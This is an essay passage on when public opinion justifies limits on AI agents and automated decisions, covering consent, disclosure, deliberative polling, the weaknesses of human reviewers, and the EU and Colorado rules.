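The public can have a say in what AI agents may do without having the final decision. Over a quarter of YouGov's respondents would let AI negotiate a major purchase for them. If everyone else voted to ban such agents, they would be deciding how other people may buy their own cars. Disliking an agent isn't a good reason to stop someone else from using it for her own affairs. A better reason would be that the agent harms other people or makes mistakes its users can't see.

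Majorities can also accept uses of AI that harm a minority. Seven in ten of Pew's respondents wanted AI to play a role in looking for benefit fraud, and most of them will never be suspected of it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system discriminated in choosing whom to investigate. The families it wrongly targeted were too few to outvote everyone else. The usual answer is that public preferences should decide only between arrangements that respect people's rights.

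The European Union gave a reason of this kind when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bases the ban on the victims' dignity and privacy, not on its popularity. It also explains to AI companies that the restriction is proportionate because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people and requires developers of general image tools to take only reasonable precautions. This justification would still hold if most voters didn't care. A legitimate limit needs a similar justification because it also applies to people who don't want it.

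### What a user can't consent to

Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent reads 400 applications, rejects 380 and books interviews with the other 20. Twelve of the applicants would have been good at the job, but the agent rejects four of them. The employer approves the shortlist, hires one of the other eight and is satisfied. The four rejected applicants have lost their chance because of the agent's mistakes, and the employer will probably never find out.

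The employer's approval doesn't justify what happened to those four applicants. An employer may risk its own money on an unreliable agent, but it can't accept a risk on the applicants' behalf. It also had little reason to look for these mistakes, since it needed only one good candidate.

People plausibly consent to the agent by applying if they know about it and can easily apply elsewhere, but not if most employers in their field use similar software. A better defence of the agent is that human recruiters also reject people who never agreed to their methods, so a lack of consent can't by itself make the agent illegitimate. But applicants can still reasonably demand protections from anyone with this power over them, such as knowing how the employer judged them and being able to correct a mistake. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that researchers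 studying human oversight usually ask whether the recruiter or judge using the AI exercises good judgement, but should also ask whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

The public strongly supports disclosure, the most basic of these protections. Among Rutgers' respondents, 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, the same share want employers to disclose when it evaluates applicants, and 77% want schools to do so for students. Fewer than 6% disagree with any of these requirements. Disclosure also avoids most of the problem with majorities, because it informs people who object to AI without stopping anyone else from using it. But an applicant who learns that software rejected her can do little about it unless she also has a right to challenge the result.

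### Whether the public knows enough

People need more knowledge to choose between safeguards such as an audit and a right of appeal than to decide whether a human should judge them, because they need some idea of which mistakes each safeguard would catch. Deliberative polls are meant to provide this knowledge, since ordinary polls miss the public's considered judgements even when their samples are good, as *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues.

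A simpler method is to inform people within the survey itself. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 American adults a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. After reading it, 79% wanted AI that makes life-changing decisions to pass a government test before anyone uses it, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit systems already in use.

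Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against these rules convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At least 36% (59 + 77 − 100) were therefore convinced by both sides. Some of them may simply have agreed with everything, since the sample came from opt-in panels. Making people choose between a policy and an objection to it reduces this problem. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, did this for most of its questions, using the strongest objection to each policy, and reports that support for oversight persisted across different wordings.

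At the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 forum on decision-making algorithms, participants deliberated about an actual law, Colorado's 2024 act. They covered work, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop or use such systems. The forum had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The lab's summary gives no results, but the sample sizes show how precise they could be. For a comparison of final answers between Colorado's participants and their control group, the margin of error is about

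1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 52 + 0.25 ÷ 67) ≈ 18 percentage points.

The figure for the national groups is about nine points. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussions would be more precise. Still, the Colorado group was too small to settle a close question for the state's legislators, and seven months later the legislators replaced the law the group had discussed.

A law that follows the conclusions of even a large deliberation would bind millions of people who never read the briefing and may disagree. This is a reason to treat the results as advice to an elected legislature, which has to defend its decision to everyone, rather than as a substitute for a vote.

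### Limits that can change

The Swiss became less willing over about 18 months to let AI make decisions, and Democrats and Republicans in the US switched positions on whether AI will act in the public interest. If laws changed with every such shift, companies and applicants could not rely on them.

Views on oversight seem steadier than feelings about AI. The Program for Public Consultation found that support for testing decision-making AI went from 81% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while support for audits went from 77% to 78%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans in February and March 2026, and 68% in June and July, thought there was too little government regulation of AI. The share among heavy users rose from 60% to 63%, so people who use AI a lot still seem to want regulation. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal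 regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict and 25% chose minimal.

These figures justify some regulation better than any particular limit. Someone who wants strict rules may not want a human to approve every loan. Opinion on specific limits can also change. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% to 74% between the two Maryland surveys, which is probably more than sampling error.

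Lawmakers can allow for such changes by setting a date to review each limit. They must also choose whether the limit lapses unless they renew it or stays unless they repeal it. This choice matters because legislatures are slow. If a ban on AI parole decisions lapses by default, companies that sell parole software benefit from delay, whereas a ban that stays by default gives them a reason to produce evidence that their systems have improved.

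The bans in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, stay in place by default, but the EU must keep them under review. The July 2026 amendment added the ban on sexual images, so reviewing limits can also mean tightening them. A good review would also consider why people wanted each limit, because a better track record for AI addresses only the objection that it makes too many mistakes.

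### When the refused AI is more accurate

A limit can do harm even if nearly everyone wants it. Suppose an AI working alone would miss 20 cancers in 10,000 scans, while a doctor using the same AI would miss 30 because she sometimes overrules it when it is right. Requiring a doctor would then delay diagnosis for ten more patients. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% said they want both an AI and a doctor to read their scans, but they weren't told about this possible harm.

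Hospitals could partly avoid the problem by letting patients choose who makes the decision, so that nobody is worse off because of other people's preferences. Parole boards can't do this, because a prisoner's choice of decision-maker would also affect the public.

A more accurate AI isn't always better, however. Gaudeul and colleagues built two versions of an AI that predicted how well people would perform in paid tasks standing in for jobs and loans. For loans, the version that used gender and nationality was correct about 92% of the time. The version without them was correct about 85% of the time, which means about seven more mistakes per 100 applicants. The researchers had too little data to test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the real gap may differ. But many people would knowingly accept some extra mistakes to keep nationality out of lending decisions.

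The objection is strongest when people would drop their refusal if they knew its consequences. Many participants in the surgery and drone experiments did drop it once they knew, though over a quarter kept the less successful doctor. Before banning a system that makes fewer mistakes, legislators should find out how many people still want the ban after hearing how many mistakes it would cause. A preference people still hold after hearing this is a much better basis for a law than an answer to a question that leaves out the consequences.

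### Reviewers who don't catch mistakes

Requiring a human reviewer seems an obvious way to combine the AI's accuracy with a person's judgement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that rely on this idea. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require that a human be free to overrule the machine, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer also understands the system and considers other evidence.

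Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. A rule about "solely" automated decisions has little effect if an official can satisfy it by approving everything. Officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so at the wrong times. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

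Making oversight "meaningful" does not clearly help either. Explanations can increase reviewers' trust in wrong answers, and automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can persist after training. Green does cite a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their screening software's errors.

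Newer experiments on hiring suggest the same. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 jobs, from systems analyst to housekeeper, with simulated AI recommendations. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose the candidates a racially biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across racial groups without AI.

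Gaudeul and colleagues tested professionals and found that deference isn't the only problem. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Some had no AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

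The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. They slightly favoured women without AI but favoured men with the biased AI, and they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the biased one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

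A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer overrules a share *h* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a human reviewer overrules half of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct decisions, the final error rate is 5% + 9% = 14%. The review increases errors even though the reviewer is five times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct decision. To reduce errors, the reviewer would need to be more than nine times as likely, or more than 49 times as likely if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. Human review of every decision therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, unless reviewers improve too.

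Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green responds that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so one that never changes a sentence is useless. Relying on the judge's discretion also shifts blame for the program's mistakes away from the officials who chose it.

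Human reviewers serve purposes beyond catching mistakes. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy. But a reviewer who has one afternoon to get through 400 files won't provide much empathy. If people want a hearing, the law should guarantee one rather than require a reviewer's signature.

Better review may also be possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the reviewer is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests reserving approval of individual decisions for cases that are high-value or involve vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. Employers and agencies could measure *h* and *f* directly by slipping decisions already known to be right or wrong into a reviewer's queue.

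Letting people appeal uses reviewers more efficiently than checking everything. Suppose that 10% of all rejections are wrong, but 40% of the rejections that people appeal are, because applicants often know something the AI got wrong. The reviewer from the earlier example would reduce the errors among these appeals from 40% to

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%.

The person who did harm by checking everything now does some good by reviewing appeals. But, as Green points out, appeals depend on people who have already been harmed, and many of them don't have the knowledge or means to appeal.

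Green proposes moving oversight from individual decisions to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The proposal still reflects what people want, since about eight in ten of the Maryland respondents favoured testing and auditing AI systems, but it gives more weight to their wish for protection than to their wish for one particular kind of protection. A remaining weakness is that most Americans doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

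### What the law gives people now

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This is close to what many people tell pollsters they want, because it lets AI assist but limits its power to make the final decision. To close the loophole Green describes, official guidance says that a decision may still count as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. But this gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of it, and overruling an accurate system at random adds mistakes.

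Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the duty doesn't yet apply to those used in hiring, education and credit. National Law Review reports that the EU moved the date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities in the amendment. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2026. But those rules mainly cover chatbots and AI-generated content. The duty to tell job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to judge them was also postponed, so Europeans are still waiting for the kind of disclosure that three-quarters of Americans want.

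Colorado's 2024 AI act, which Stanford's participants discussed, required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and manage their risks, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

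Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the employer would have to tell applicants about its screening agent beforehand, although a prominent link or posting is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to describe the decision and the agent's part in it. The applicant could then ask to correct false information and have a human reconsider the decision. The law applies whenever AI is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, so the employer couldn't avoid it by having a recruiter click "approve". In this respect, it is stronger than a rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions.

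The law also tries to prevent rubber-stamping. It requires a reviewer who has training, authority to change the decision and access to the relevant evidence, and who "does not default to the system output". But it sets no measure of how often a reviewer should catch mistakes, and the employer chooses the reviewer. In Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that a rejected applicant may not get an independent judgement.

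Employers have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act required it "if feasible", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The new wording seems to make it easier for an employer with 380 rejected applicants to argue that reviews cost too much. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it, so people can't sue. The law also doesn't cover parole decisions, although few people would let AI make them.

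Roughly half of Rutgers' respondents wanted AI kept out of hiring or lending altogether, but neither the European rules nor Colorado's law does this. Colorado's law doesn't require a human to make the initial decision. State laws like this may not last. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) describes a White House plan for a federal standard that would override them, after two attempts in Congress failed.

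### Candidate limits

The case for limiting what an AI agent may do is strongest when people still want the limit after hearing the objections, when it protects someone who never agreed to the agent's use, and when there is reason to think it works. Few proposed limits do well on all three counts.

| Possible limit | Evidence of support | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when AI evaluates them | 76% to 77% in favour and under 6% against (Rutgers) | Knowing about the AI doesn't let them change the result |
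| Test decision-making AI before use and audit it afterwards | 79% and 78% in favour after reading both sides (Program for Public Consultation) | Most people doubt the government will ensure appropriate use |
| Let people appeal to a human | Fewer than one in ten want AI to have the final word in serious decisions | People who don't know about a mistake won't appeal |
| Require a human to approve every serious decision | The same finding, and 81% want a human as well as AI to read scans (Quinnipiac University) | Reviewers may miss the AI's mistakes and add their own |
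| Keep AI out of hiring, loans and parole | 45% to 54% want no AI in such decisions (Rutgers) | The public is divided, and the ban does harm if AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Make agents ask their user before high-stakes actions | About eight in ten participants in Global Dialogues prefer this | The user can't consent for anyone else |
| Ban lethal autonomous weapons by treaty | 74% in favour after reading both sides (Program for Public Consultation) | Support has fallen, and many people accept such weapons if they spare civilians |
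| Ban AI that sets its own goals | About eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control | Pollsters have hardly ever asked about goal-setting itself |
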